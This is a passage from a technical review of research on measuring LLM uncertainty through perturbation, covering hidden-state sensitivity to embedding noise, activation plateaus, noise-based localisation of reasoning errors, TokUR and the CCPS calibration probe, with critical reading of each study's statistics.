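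$$\text{gap} = \frac{\bar S_{\text{wrong}} - \bar S_{\text{correct}}}{\bar S_{\text{correct}}}$$

A positive gap means the hidden state moved further for the confidently wrong items. The measurement covers only the stage when the model processes the prompt. This limit matters most for the DeepSeek model, which normally writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

### A gap of a few percent

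All three gaps were positive and small:

| Model | Gap | 95% interval | Entirely within ±10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.2% | −2.8% to +7.5% | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | +6.1% | −1.0% to +13.2% | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.4% | −5.9% to +6.9% | Yes |

In DeepSeek, for example, the hidden state moved 14.62 times as far as the embeddings when the model was confidently correct and 15.50 times as far when it was confidently wrong. The intervals come from a bootstrap, which recalculates the gap on many random resamples of the items and gives the range of the results.

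Every interval contains zero, but that alone is weak evidence of no difference, because a very small experiment would also produce such intervals. Okutomi therefore set an equivalence margin of 10% in either direction, treating any gap within it as too small to matter in practice. He accepted the two groups as equivalent only if the whole interval lay inside that margin. Llama and Qwen meet this standard, but the result for DeepSeek is inconclusive because its interval extends to 13.2%, which makes its data compatible with both no gap and a gap larger than the margin.

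The conclusion depends on the size of the margin, which is a judgement. With a margin of 5%, none of the three models would pass. The three positive gaps are also weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because all three models received the same questions and the DeepSeek model is a Llama model with further training.

### Whose errors define the groups

The errors in this experiment probably came from a different model than the ones Okutomi probed. He states that all the answers under the three instructions came from gpt-4.1-mini, a commercial OpenAI model whose hidden states are not public. He describes the two groups as a split of the items under the forced-answer instruction. This implies that items were classed as confidently wrong based on gpt-4.1-mini's answers, although he never says so explicitly.

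He does not give the group sizes either, but they can be estimated if this reading is right. When forced to answer, gpt-4.1-mini was confidently wrong on 21.1% of the 532 items, or about 112. It was correct on 63.9%, so the confidently correct group has at most about 340. With groups of this size, the interval widths imply that a single question's ratio typically differs from its group's average by a quarter to a third. Even DeepSeek's gap is less than a fifth of that spread, so sensitivity would rank individual questions only slightly better than chance.

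The experiment would then show whether questions that mislead gpt-4.1-mini produce more movement in Llama, but Okutomi set out to answer a slightly different question. Llama may get many of those questions right, or get them wrong with low confidence, and any such mismatch shrinks the measured gap. Suppose Llama's hidden state moves further only when Llama itself is wrong, and Llama is wrong on 60% of the first group and 20% of the second. The measured gap of 2.2% would then correspond to a true gap of about 5.6%, and the upper end of the interval to about 19%, far outside the margin.

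Those shares are invented, and the mismatch could be smaller, since models trained on similar text probably share many misconceptions. Fixing it would take little work: running each of the three models on the 532 questions, then regrouping the existing sensitivity values by that model's own answers and its confidence in them, taken from its token probabilities. Until then, the result is fairly good evidence that misleading questions do not produce much more movement than other questions, and weaker evidence about a model's own confident errors.

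### Other noise levels, reworded questions and smaller models

A difference might appear at one noise level but not at another, so Okutomi repeated the final-layer comparison on DeepSeek and Qwen at eight levels, from 0.0025 to 0.05. The comparison covered four domains that he classes as high-risk: medical epidemiology, social statistics, diplomatic history and the cultural industries. The gap stayed small at every level and followed no consistent trend.

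In DeepSeek's deeper layers, the ratio itself fell by a factor of two to three as the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.005 to 0.05, so ten times as much noise produced only about three to five times as much movement. The ratio would have stayed constant if the model were linear. Okutomi attributes the drop to RMSNorm and the model's other nonlinear parts, and treats the ratio as an order-of-magnitude measure.

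He also replaced the noise with rewrites that preserve a question's meaning, and measured the relative shift of the final-layer hidden state:

| Model and instruction | Confidently correct | Confidently wrong | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, standard | 0.285 | 0.307 | +8% |
| DeepSeek, self-critical | 0.156 | 0.152 | −3% |
| Qwen, standard | 0.196 | 0.221 | +13% |
| Qwen, self-critical | 0.122 | 0.121 | −1% |

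Okutomi reports absolute differences of 0.022 for DeepSeek and 0.025 for Qwen under the standard instruction, and concludes that they extend his negative result beyond random noise. The percentage differences support this conclusion less well, because both are larger than the corresponding gaps under noise, and Qwen's exceeds the 10% margin he applied in the main experiment. He gives no intervals, so the differences may be due to chance, but it remains possible that a change of wording exposes a weakness that random noise misses.

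Two smaller models, TinyLlama-1B-Chat and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, gave results closer to those of the main experiment. On the high-risk domains, their average sensitivity was slightly lower for confidently wrong items than for confidently correct ones, by no more than 2 to 3%. All five models are small by current standards, and the pattern may not hold for much larger ones.

### What the self-critical instruction changes

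The self-critical instruction lowered average sensitivity at every depth Okutomi examined, in all three main models. This would be encouraging if sensitivity caused errors, but part of the drop may reflect the longer prompt. The shift caused by rewriting the question also fell, by more than a third, and prompt length may explain part of that too, since a reworded question makes up a smaller share of a longer prompt.

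The answers also did not improve in the way a repair of faulty computation would suggest. Under the self-critical instruction, gpt-4.1-mini answered only 57.1% of the questions. Confident errors fell from 21.1% of all items to 6.4%, but accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.9% to 67.4%. Wrong answers fell by 48%, from about 192 to 99, and correct answers fell by 40%, from about 340 to 205, so the instruction did only slightly better than abstaining at random.

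Okutomi also built a stricter version in which gpt-4.1-mini had to report specific obstacles to a justified answer, such as a vague comparison or a need for private data. A fixed rule then decided whether to accept the answer. With the confidence threshold that worked best on a separate set of questions, accuracy reached 80%, but the system answered only 13.4% of the 335 test questions.

He concludes that the self-critical instruction damps the hidden states without selectively repairing wrong answers. The results from the rewrites fit this, since the instruction reduced movement for both groups. But the link between damping and behaviour is indirect, because the sensitivity values come from the three open models and the abstentions come from gpt-4.1-mini.

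### Why a wrong answer might be hard to move

Okutomi offers several hypotheses to explain stable errors. One builds on the dilution of noise in Qwen's long hidden states. DeepSeek has shorter states and high sensitivity, and Llama lies between the two. He suggests that longer states are harder to shift once the model has settled on an answer, whether right or wrong.

To investigate the mechanism further, he proposes estimating the Jacobian more directly, either through its products with chosen vectors or by approximating one layer at a time as a linear function. This would show at which layers the disturbance shrinks. A simpler check is to scale the noise in proportion to the length of the state it disturbs. If Qwen and Llama then respond alike, state length accounts for the difference between them. That still wouldn't explain why some answers are wrong, which would require comparing the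 lengths for correct and incorrect answers within one model.

Another hypothesis is compression. A model might represent Sydney and Canberra mainly as well-known Australian cities and lose the distinction that decides which one is the capital. Noise could then push the hidden state around within that region without ever bringing the correct answer closer. Okutomi names several geometric quantities that could test this. The first is effective rank, which measures how many dimensions a set of hidden states really occupies. In its usual form, it is calculated from the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the states' covariance matrix:

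$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Bigr), \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

The effective rank is 10 if the states vary equally along ten directions, and 1.4 if 90% of the variance lies along one direction and 10% along another. Anisotropy, a related quantity, measures how strongly the states point the same way. Okutomi also suggests calculating the effective rank of the displacements that noise or rewording produces. Truth-separability measures how well a single direction in the hidden states distinguishes true statements from false ones.

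If the compression hypothesis is right, hidden states should have a low effective rank where the model is confidently wrong, and true and false should be harder to separate there. If a simple classifier could separate them just as well in these cases as elsewhere, the hidden states would still contain the distinction, which would count against the hypothesis. The comparison needs groups of equal size. The covariance matrix of 112 states can have at most 111 nonzero eigenvalues, however many dimensions the model uses, so a smaller group of errors could seem compressed merely because it is smaller.

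Okutomi also suggests that stable errors behave like attractors. Researchers studying the geometry of hidden states have found something similar, and their results are also relevant to whether weak random noise is a good test of fragility.

### Flat regions around real hidden states

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Heimersheim and Mendel examined how far one can move a hidden state before the output changes. They used GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with hidden states of 768 numbers, and ten-token pieces of web text. They changed the last token's hidden state after the first layer, ran the remaining layers, and measured the change in the next-token probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more.

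In one version of the experiment, they rotated the hidden state without changing its length. The output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which moved the state by about two thirds of its length. They called this flat stretch an activation plateau. For comparison, they generated artificial states from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. When they perturbed these, the output began to change at once.

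Because of such a plateau, weak noise may not show how easily an answer can be overturned. Suppose one answer changes after the hidden state moves 5 units and another after 20. Noise that moves both states by 1 unit leaves them inside their plateaus. The measured ratios could then be identical, even though the first answer is much easier to overturn, because the ratio describes only the slope near the original state. Fragility in the everyday sense depends on the distance to the plateau's edge.

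*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, a 2024 paper on the same phenomenon, found that training produces these regions. Models with random parameters did not have them, and the boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models. Dissimilar prompts occupied different regions and led to different predictions. A path between two prompts typically crossed only one boundary, although hundreds or thousands of internal gates switched along the way. A measurement well inside a region can reveal less about where the boundary lies when the boundary is sharper, which is another reason not to extend Okutomi's result to large models.

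*Activation Plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) describes the same pattern for a gradual transition from one input to another. Activations in the later layers change little for most of the transition but shift rapidly somewhere in the middle.

Okutomi's noise may not have stayed inside such a region. If the numbers in an embedding have a root-mean-square size of 0.02, noise of 0.01 turns the embedding by about 27 degrees, and noise of 0.05 by about 68. The comparison with GPT-2 is rough, since the models differ and he disturbed every token before the first layer. But on a plateau the ratio should start low and rise once the noise reaches the edge. In DeepSeek it fell, possibly because even the weakest noise had already carried many states past the edge. Counting how often the noise changed the answer would help settle this.

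### Directions that carry meaning

The direction of a disturbance may matter as much as its size. Heimersheim and Mendel also moved real hidden states towards those of unrelated texts, and the output changed sooner than when they moved the states in random directions. Noise of equal strength in every direction, the kind that Okutomi adds to the embeddings, had much less effect than moves in random directions matched to the covariance of real states.

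Their explanation starts from the idea that a model represents far more features, such as topics or grammatical properties, than its hidden state has dimensions. The features must share dimensions and interfere slightly with each other, so the model needs a way to suppress interference below some threshold. A random disturbance in 768 dimensions puts only about 1/28 of its length along any one feature, which is too little to pass that threshold. A step towards another real state concentrates the change in fewer features, so a shorter step is enough to pass it.

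This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the plateau itself. In September 2024, Heimersheim added a note that he had become less confident in it, because later work with a colleague showed that the choice of random directions for comparison might explain much of the difference. According to the report, the plateaus could also have a trivial cause, namely that GPT-2 behaves oddly when its hidden states are unlike any that real text produces.

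Other experiments used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to break a hidden state down into a limited number of features. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that states assembled from such features have less pronounced plateaus than real ones. It also cites Wes Gurnee's finding that replacing a hidden state with its sparse autoencoder reconstruction changed the predictions more than replacing it with a random vector equally far from the original. This result counts against any measure based on distance alone.

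*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) uses a stricter comparison. It disturbs hidden states along six kinds of direction, three of which are candidates for real features. One is the contrastive direction, the difference between two states that are matched for a concept. The controls include differences between randomly paired states, which resemble contrastive directions in everything except meaning. A stronger response to the contrastive directions would therefore be hard to attribute to the general shape of the data, as the 2024 result could be. The paper also avoids measuring at the last layer, which is known to behave atypically and is the layer Okutomi's equivalence test uses.

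This work suggests that random noise on the embeddings is a poor way to look for fragile answers. It could miss an answer that changes easily in one meaningful direction, which is consistent with the larger gaps Okutomi found with reworded questions. His negative result therefore applies only to fragility under random noise, and a more targeted disturbance might still separate errors from correct answers.

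There is also a reason to expect that confident errors might not be more fragile. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) tracked how successive layers transform simple curves through the space of hidden states. Real states lay in distinct basins that attract nearby states, unlike artificial states with similar statistics. Steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour, moved them from one basin to another. When the researchers adjusted the vector's strength so that the states crossed into another basin, the model became much more likely to switch to the intended language.

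The paper hypothesizes that the layers guide disturbed states back towards regions that produce coherent text. But coherent text can be false, as "Yes" is as coherent an answer to the question about Sydney as "No". If the hypothesis is right, the layers could therefore protect a firmly learned error from disturbance just as well as they protect a fact.

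## Finding the uncertain step in written-out reasoning

A model that reasons in writing can produce dozens of steps before its final answer, and a single mistake may make that answer wrong. Okutomi's null result for factual yes-or-no questions doesn't settle whether noise can help find that mistake, because he measured the hidden state before the model had written anything. Wen and colleagues (February 2026, revised October 2026) perturb a finished response and look for the words whose probability changes most. They measure changes in the prediction rather than the hidden state, so their results are only indirect evidence about hidden-state sensitivity.

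### Adding noise to a finished response

Wen and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the question and the complete response, with a standard deviation of 0.001, a tenth of Okutomi's level. Let $f_t$ be the log-probability of token $t$ in the response, which depends on the embeddings $H$ of all the tokens before it. The score is the variance of $f_t$ over 20 draws of the noise $\varepsilon$:

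$$\text{Var}_\varepsilon\bigl[f_t(H+\varepsilon)\bigr] \approx \sigma^2 \lVert \nabla f_t \rVert^2$$

The gradient $\nabla f_t$ is a Jacobian with a single row, and the draws measure its length indirectly. A variance from 20 draws is typically off by about a third, but using 40 gave almost no improvement.

The adversarial version chooses the direction of the disturbance instead of leaving it to chance. A backward pass through the model computes the gradient of $F$, the total log-probability of the response. Each number in the embeddings then moves by $\alpha = 0.0001$ in whichever direction lowers $F$, and a forward pass gives the new probabilities:

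$$\hat{H} = H - \alpha\,\text{sgn}(\nabla F), \qquad \text{score}_t = f_t(H) - f_t(\hat{H}) \approx \alpha\,\nabla f_t \cdot \text{sgn}(\nabla F)$$

All tokens share this one direction, so a token scores high if the change that lowers the probability of the whole response also lowers that token's probability. A token that becomes more probable gets a negative score.

An aligned step of this kind is far more effective than random noise. Suppose a single token dominates $F$ in a 100-token text, each embedding has 4,096 numbers, and the gradient's entries are roughly normally distributed. The step then lowers the token's log-probability about 50 times as much as a typical draw of noise changes it, although it moves each number in the embeddings only a tenth as far. This partly answers the objection that random noise rarely moves the embeddings in the directions that matter.

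### Why an improbable word can be stable

The word "At" came from a football puzzle in which players swap positions and the model has to track Claire. She is the goalkeeper and trades places with Alice, the right midfielder, but the model wrote that Claire was now "left" midfielder. It gave "left" a probability of 0.773 and the correct word, "right", 0.222. Adding noise to the embeddings lowered "left" to 0.696 and raised "right" to 0.295. The probability of "At", which opened a later sentence, fell only from 0.252 to 0.248.

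Token probability would therefore flag the harmless word, and sensitivity flags the mistake. The log-probability of "left" fell by 0.105, more than six times as much as that of "At", which fell by 0.016. For any token with probability $p$, a small change satisfies

$$\Delta \log p \approx (1-p)\;\Delta \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The last factor is the change in the token's log-odds, which compare its probability with the combined probability of all other tokens. The log-odds of "left" fell by 0.40 and those of "At" by only 0.02. Several openings suited the sentence about equally well, and the noise hardly changed their relative probabilities. The choice between "left" and "right" depended on earlier statements about who stood where, and the noise disturbed those statements.

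The factor $1-p$ also creates a weakness, because a confidently wrong word can get a high score only if noise shifts its log-odds a great deal. If the model had given "left" a probability of 0.999, the same fall of 0.40 in the log-odds would have lowered its log-probability by only about 0.0005, much less than the change for "At". The February version measured the variance of the probability itself, which has the same problem, because a small change in $p$ equals $p(1-p)$ times the change in the log-odds.

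In another of Wen and colleagues' examples, a puzzle about who is lying, the model wrote that someone was "telling" the truth when that person was lying. Adding noise to the embeddings lowered the probability of "telling" from 0.439 to 0.401, while that of the harmless word "she" fell from 0.220 to 0.214. When they let the model continue from the noisy embeddings, its text stayed coherent and on topic, so the noise had not broken the model.

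### How often the score finds the first mistake

In their main test, Wen and colleagues use competition problems from MATH and logic puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard. They treat each sentence of a response as a step and give it the score of its highest-scoring token. The method succeeds if the first wrong step is among the top 10% or 20% of steps by score. Later mistakes don't count, because a model can derive them confidently from the first one.

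GPT-5.6, a much stronger OpenAI model, marked the first wrong step in each response. A human inspector checked 180 of these labels, looking for earlier errors, and agreed with 169 (93.9%). All 180 responses contained a mistake. The inspector also checked 30 responses that GPT-5.6 had classed as free of errors, confirming 29 and finding one ambiguous. The inspector saw GPT-5.6's labels before judging the responses, which may have raised the agreement rate.

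The following results are for 300 responses with wrong final answers from each model and dataset. They give the share in which the top 10% of steps included the first mistake:

| Method | MATH: Llama | MATH: Qwen | MATH: Mistral | Logic: Llama | Logic: Qwen | Logic: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 18% | 21% | 15% | 21% | 28% | 17% |
| Token entropy | 19% | 24% | 14% | 21% | 26% | 15% |
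| CCP | 19% | 31% | 20% | 26% | 31% | 20% |
| TokUR | 27% | 26% | 28% | 27% | 29% | 26% |
| Random noise | 40% | 32% | 32% | 34% | 39% | 28% |
| Adversarial noise | 45% | 35% | 35% | 43% | 40% | 36% |

The models are Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. CCP is a form of token probability that corrects for differences in wording. TokUR (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) perturbs the model's weights instead of its input. Choosing steps at random would succeed about 10% of the time, or somewhat more often in short responses, because every method is allowed to flag at least one step.

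Both kinds of noise did much better than plain token probability for Llama and Mistral. For Qwen on MATH, adversarial noise had little advantage over CCP, which corrects token probability for wording. Adversarial noise succeeded in 35% of cases and CCP in 31%, with a margin of error of nearly six points on each figure. When the methods could flag 20% of the steps, adversarial noise scored 52% and CCP 50%. CCP achieved most of the same gain for that model, so Wen and colleagues' description of the advantage over all the baselines as clear and consistent is too strong for Qwen on MATH.

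Taking the highest token score in each sentence also favours long sentences, which have more chances to contain a high value. This bias affects token probability and entropy in the same way, so it doesn't explain the difference between them and the noise scores. Comparing the results with those from choosing the longest sentences would show how much the bias contributes to the absolute figures.

Wen and colleagues also tested two newer models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-27B, on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They used 100 responses containing an error from each model, with responses about 2,000 tokens long. Adversarial noise placed the first mistake among the 10% of steps rated most uncertain in 32% and 36% of cases, compared with 21% and 23% for token probability and 23% and 30% for CCP. These results are in the same direction as the earlier ones, but with so few responses the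 smaller differences may be due to chance. The human check of 180 labels covered only MATH and the logic puzzles, not GPQA.

### Correct steps that could have gone wrong

To test whether the score also finds fragile correct steps, Wen and colleagues collected 100 responses per model and dataset in which every step was correct, although no more than 70% of repeated answers to the question agreed. They define the risk of step $s_i$ as the chance that the model makes an error there when it writes the step again:

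$$\text{risk}(s_i) = \Pr(\text{new } s_i \text{ is wrong} \mid \text{the steps before it are correct})$$

They estimated the risk of an error in a sentence by generating the sentence ten times from the same preceding text and having GPT-5.6 judge each version. Human reviewers checked 80 of the judgements and agreed with 97.5% of them. In one algebra problem, the model correctly combined $-4$ and $-\tfrac{6}{7}$ into $-\tfrac{34}{7}$, but the token "34" had a high sensitivity score. In the ten new versions, the model wrote 32 five times and 38 once, so the risk was 0.6.

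Wen and colleagues recorded the greatest risk in each response among the 10% of steps with the highest scores. On MATH, this risk averaged 0.31 for adversarial noise and 0.22 for token probability with Llama, and 0.22 and 0.14 with Qwen. The gaps were similar on the logic puzzles, and the margin of error was about 0.05. Since none of the original steps was wrong, this is direct evidence that the score responds to instability as well as to mistakes.

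Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, had already tested instability more thoroughly. At each position in a response, they substitute other probable tokens, let the model finish the text many times, and record how the final answers change. This requires no access to the model's weights and no artificial noise, but it takes a lot of computation. A 200-token response, with two probable tokens at each position and 30 continuations per token, would need 12,000 continuations.

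Embedding noise takes much less compute. On one GPU, Llama-3.1-8B took an average of 12.79 seconds to write a response. The 20 noisy runs added 0.90 seconds, and the adversarial version added 0.28 seconds and about 3 GB of memory. Scoring is faster than writing because a model generates tokens one at a time but can process a finished text in parallel.

In a simulation of how someone might use the scores, GPT-5.6 inspected the flagged steps and explained any new error it found, and the original model then revised its answer. The procedure applied only to questions on which repeated answers often disagreed. On 100 precalculus problems, Llama's accuracy was 43% with majority voting alone. It stayed at 43% when GPT-5.6 inspected the top 10% of steps ranked by token probability, and rose to 51% when the steps were ranked by adversarial noise. With 20% of the steps, both methods reached 54%. Ranking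 by adversarial noise therefore helped when GPT-5.6 could inspect very few steps. Much of the remaining benefit may come from the stronger model's advice, and the experiment has no control in which GPT-5.6 inspects randomly chosen steps.

### Locating uncertainty and quantifying it

Every response in the first test contained a mistake, so the test measured only how well the score locates mistakes. Estimating how likely a response is to be wrong is a different task, and a score that works for one can fail at the other. Suppose the steps of a wrong solution score 1, 2 and 9, and the step scoring 9 contains the mistake, while the steps of a correct solution to another problem score 11, 12 and 15. The highest score in the wrong solution falls on the mistake, but ranking all six steps together puts every step of the correct solution above it.

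Wen and colleagues accept this limit. Their scores rank steps within a response, but are not probabilities of error and may not be comparable between questions. They found higher peaks in three uncertain responses than in three stable ones, but six examples are too few to establish a threshold. They instead use agreement between repeated answers to decide which responses need inspection.

*TokUR* deals mainly with the second task. It adds random noise to the matrices that control attention, and each noisy copy of the model gives its own next-token distribution $p_m$. With $M$ copies and an average distribution $\bar{p}$, the entropy splits into two parts:

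$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) + \Bigl[H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)\Bigr]$$

The first term, the average spread within each copy, is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty. The bracketed term measures disagreement between the copies and is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty. If two copies assign "left" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the total is 0.61 and the disagreement is 0.10. If both assign it 0.7, the total is again 0.61 but the disagreement is zero.

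The method adds up the token values to score the whole response. On MATH500, a subset of MATH, the disagreement term detected Llama-3.1-8B's wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.83, while token probability reached only 0.55. However, that comparison divides the token-probability score by the length of the response and leaves the TokUR score undivided. An additional test with the smaller Llama-3.2-1B shows how much this matters:

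| Score | AUROC, summed over tokens | AUROC, averaged over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| TokUR, total | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| TokUR, disagreement | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Length of the response alone | 0.76 | n/a |

Long solutions were more often wrong, so any score that grows with length appears to detect errors well. For the larger Llama, too, summed token probability reached 0.81, only about two points below TokUR, so perturbing the weights contributed very little to the main result. The disagreement term kept a modest advantage after averaging, which suggests that it contains some information of its own.

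To locate mistakes, Wen and colleagues used this disagreement term without summing it over the response, so it could not benefit from length in the same way. They also chose new settings after some exploration, with weaker noise than the original and only two copies of the model. Even so, TokUR usually located the first mistake more often than token probability did. Two quite different disturbances therefore both give some information about where reasoning goes wrong, though noise on the embeddings gives more.

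### Why the method fails on biographies

The picture reverses for factual claims. FactScore is a benchmark in which a model writes biographies of well-known people, and the evaluation checks individual claims. The following AUROC values show how well three methods detected false claims:

| Method | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Adversarial noise | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
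| Graph Uncertainty (repeated sampling) | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Graph Uncertainty generates several biographies and scores each claim by how well it connects to the others across the samples. It was among the weaker methods in the mathematics and logic tests, partly because it also flags the steps that follow from the first mistake. The two noise scores clearly succeeded on mathematics but did poorly on biographies. On Qwen and Mistral, they were worse than all six other methods in the comparison, including token probability and entropy. On Llama, they were in the middle.

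Wen and colleagues suggest that factual errors have a different cause. They cite a 2020 study by Maynez and colleagues, which found that between 63% and 72% of machine-written summaries contained material the source text did not support. If a false claim does not depend on the preceding text, disturbing that text will hardly affect it. This is plausible and follows from the formula, since the gradient is small when the context has little influence on a word.

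It also conflicts with the reasoning in their February version that noise should most easily disrupt words with weak support in the context. Weak support can't explain both high and low sensitivity. The examples suggest, more precisely, that the score is high when a word depends strongly on the context but the context does not firmly determine it. The choice between "left" and "right" fits this description, but a birth year that the model invents may not, because nothing earlier in the biography bears on it.

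The good results from repeated sampling support this account. Sampling misses firmly learned falsehoods, so many of these claims must have varied between samples. The model probably had a wide distribution over possible years or places, and noise left it roughly unchanged, as with "At". Ignoring choices that are widely spread but stable under noise is useful for phrasing but harmful for facts.

TokUR's results on FactScore with Qwen2.5-3B show a similar pattern. Overall, 52% of the claims were correct. The share fell to 45% in the half of the responses with the least disagreement between noisy copies, but rose to 62% in the half with the lowest average spread within each copy. Some of this gain may again come from length, because shorter biographies have lower sums.

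The measure can also miss confident errors in reasoning. In one logic puzzle, Qwen correctly worked out that a tractor was the second oldest of five vehicles, then listed it as the second newest. The first token of "Tractor" scored higher than its immediate neighbours, but words such as "ranking" and "Newest" scored higher still. Wen and colleagues also warn in the first version of their paper that when a task has several valid routes, scores may be high wherever the model chooses between them, even if every route leads to the right answer.

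### One changed token separates two runs

Wen and colleagues keep the text fixed, so a disturbance can change probabilities but not the words that follow. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) let the model write freely after a disturbance. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to reason in writing, with greedy decoding, so two runs from the same input should give identical text. They added a random disturbance with a total length of at most 0.0005 to the prompt's embeddings. By comparison, Wen and colleagues' random noise has a length of about 0.64 in a 100-token text with Llama's embeddings.

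At first the two runs produced the same tokens and differed only in their hidden states, and the distance between these could shrink. Then one run produced a different token. That token became part of the input for everything after it, and the hidden states separated rapidly until the distance stopped growing. About 90% of the pairs followed this pattern. Jaca and colleagues regard such sensitivity to the starting point as a sign of chaos, although their distance curves poorly matched the smooth exponential growth of textbook chaotic systems.

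They also restricted how far back each token could attend. With a window of one token, the disturbance could not spread and the runs never diverged. With very small windows, they diverged almost immediately. At intermediate sizes, identical new text filled the window before any token changed, so new tokens could no longer attend to the disturbed prompt. With larger windows, tokens could still attend to the prompt and the runs eventually diverged, which is good evidence that attention carries the disturbance forward.

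So the timing of a hidden-state measurement matters. Two runs whose hidden states are close early on can still differ greatly later. After the first changed token, a large distance mostly reflects that the model is processing different text. Jaca and colleagues therefore also record the number of tokens before the runs first differ. Such a small disturbance probably changes a token only where the top two candidates are almost tied, and the choice between them may be as minor as whether a sentence opens with "At" or "After".

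They did not test whether divergence goes with wrong answers, and their example prompts ask for essays on subjects such as interstellar propulsion. Bigelow and colleagues found a case in which a single position did decide the answer. They gave GPT-3.5 a question whose correct answer was the actress Robin Tunney. When they resampled from any of the early tokens, she was the most common outcome, but at token 34 the outcomes suddenly switched to Mia Sara, the wrong answer.

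## Perturbing the hidden state itself to predict correctness

Disturbing a hidden state instead of the input tests only the computation after that state. Suppose a model is asked whether Sydney is the capital of Australia and confuses Sydney with Canberra in layer 5. If a researcher disturbs the hidden state at layer 20, that state already contains the error, so the test can show only how reliably the remaining layers turn the error into "Yes".

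*Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi et al., 2025) introduces CCPS, a method that perturbs the model's final hidden state, just before the output matrix and softmax. A trained classifier then uses the effect of the perturbation to predict whether the model's answer is correct.

### Pushing the model away from its own answer

The model first answers the question as usual. For each token of the answer, CCPS takes the final hidden state $h$ that produced it and computes the gradient of $-\log o_k$, where $o_k$ is the probability of the chosen token $k$. Moving $h$ along this gradient lowers the token's probability as steeply as possible. CCPS scales the gradient to length 1, which gives a direction $d$, and moves the hidden state along it in five steps:

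$$h_s = h + 4s\,d, \qquad s = 1, \dots, 5$$

The last step is 20 units from the start. At each step, the output matrix gives new logits and softmax gives new probabilities.

The gradient follows from the derivative of softmax given earlier, $\partial o_k / \partial h = o_k(w_k - \mu)$. Dividing by $o_k$ gives the gradient of $\log o_k$, and reversing the sign gives

$$\nabla_h(-\log o_k) = \mu - w_k = \sum_{j \neq k} o_j\,(w_j - w_k)$$

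This is the mean output embedding minus the embedding of the chosen token. The sum on the right shows that CCPS pushes the hidden state towards every rival token at once, each in proportion to its probability.

CCPS records 75 numbers for each token. Twelve describe the undisturbed prediction, including its probability, entropy and logit margin. Three describe the disturbance as a whole: the length of the gradient, the distance at which the leading token changes, and the total loss of log-probability over the five steps. The other 60 are the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation, across the steps, of 15 quantities such as the new entropy and the divergence from the original distribution. Four of these 60 are useless because they summarise how far the hidden state has moved, which is 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 at the five steps for every token with a nonzero gradient.

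The classifier is tiny, with 9,542 parameters for multiple-choice answers and about 22,000 for longer ones. It first learns to place correct and incorrect answers in different regions of a small vector space, then to output a probability of correctness. For each model, Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained the classifier on about 18,600 answers to public question sets, with each answer labelled right or wrong. CCPS is therefore a trained probe whose inputs include sensitivity measurements.

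### The distance to a changed prediction

One of the 75 features has a simple geometric meaning. Suppose only two tokens have any real chance. Their logit margin is $m = (w_1 - w_2)^\top h$, and their output embeddings lie a distance $r$ apart. Moving the hidden state by $\delta$ changes the margin by $(w_1 - w_2)^\top \delta$, which is at most $r$ times the length of $\delta$. To reduce the margin to zero, the hidden state must therefore move at least

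$$\text{distance} = \frac{m}{r}$$

and a straight move along $w_2 - w_1$ needs no more than that. The result is exact, because the logits are a linear function of the final hidden state. CCPS follows this shortest route when there are only two candidates, since $\mu - w_1 = (1-p)(w_2 - w_1)$.

In the Sydney example, "No" has a margin of 2.0 over "Yes". If their output embeddings are 0.4 apart, the prediction changes after 2.0/0.4 = 5 units. Each CCPS step of 4 units reduces the margin by 1.6:

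| Distance moved | Logit margin of "No" | Probability of "No" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 8 | −1.2 | 0.23 |
| 12 | −2.8 | 0.06 |
| 16 | −4.4 | 0.01 |
| 20 | −6.0 | 0.002 |

With steps this coarse, we know only that the change happens between 4 and 8, but the formula gives the exact distance without any steps. With $r = 1$, the first step would reverse every two-way choice in which the leading token has a probability below about 98%.

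A distance $r$ near 1 is realistic for at least one pair of tokens in Llama-3.1-8B. In the arithmetic problem about Felix and his branches, Liu, Wang and colleagues measured a logit margin of 11.29 and a Token Constraint Bound of 49,450. If two tokens dominate, these values imply that $r$ is about 1.1. The prediction would then change after the hidden state moved about 10 units, a distance nearly five thousand times smaller than the bound.

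The distance to a changed prediction also avoids the bound's problem with flat distributions, because it is zero when the leading tokens are tied. But like the margin, it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one, because a "Yes" with a margin of 2.0 would also have a distance of 5.

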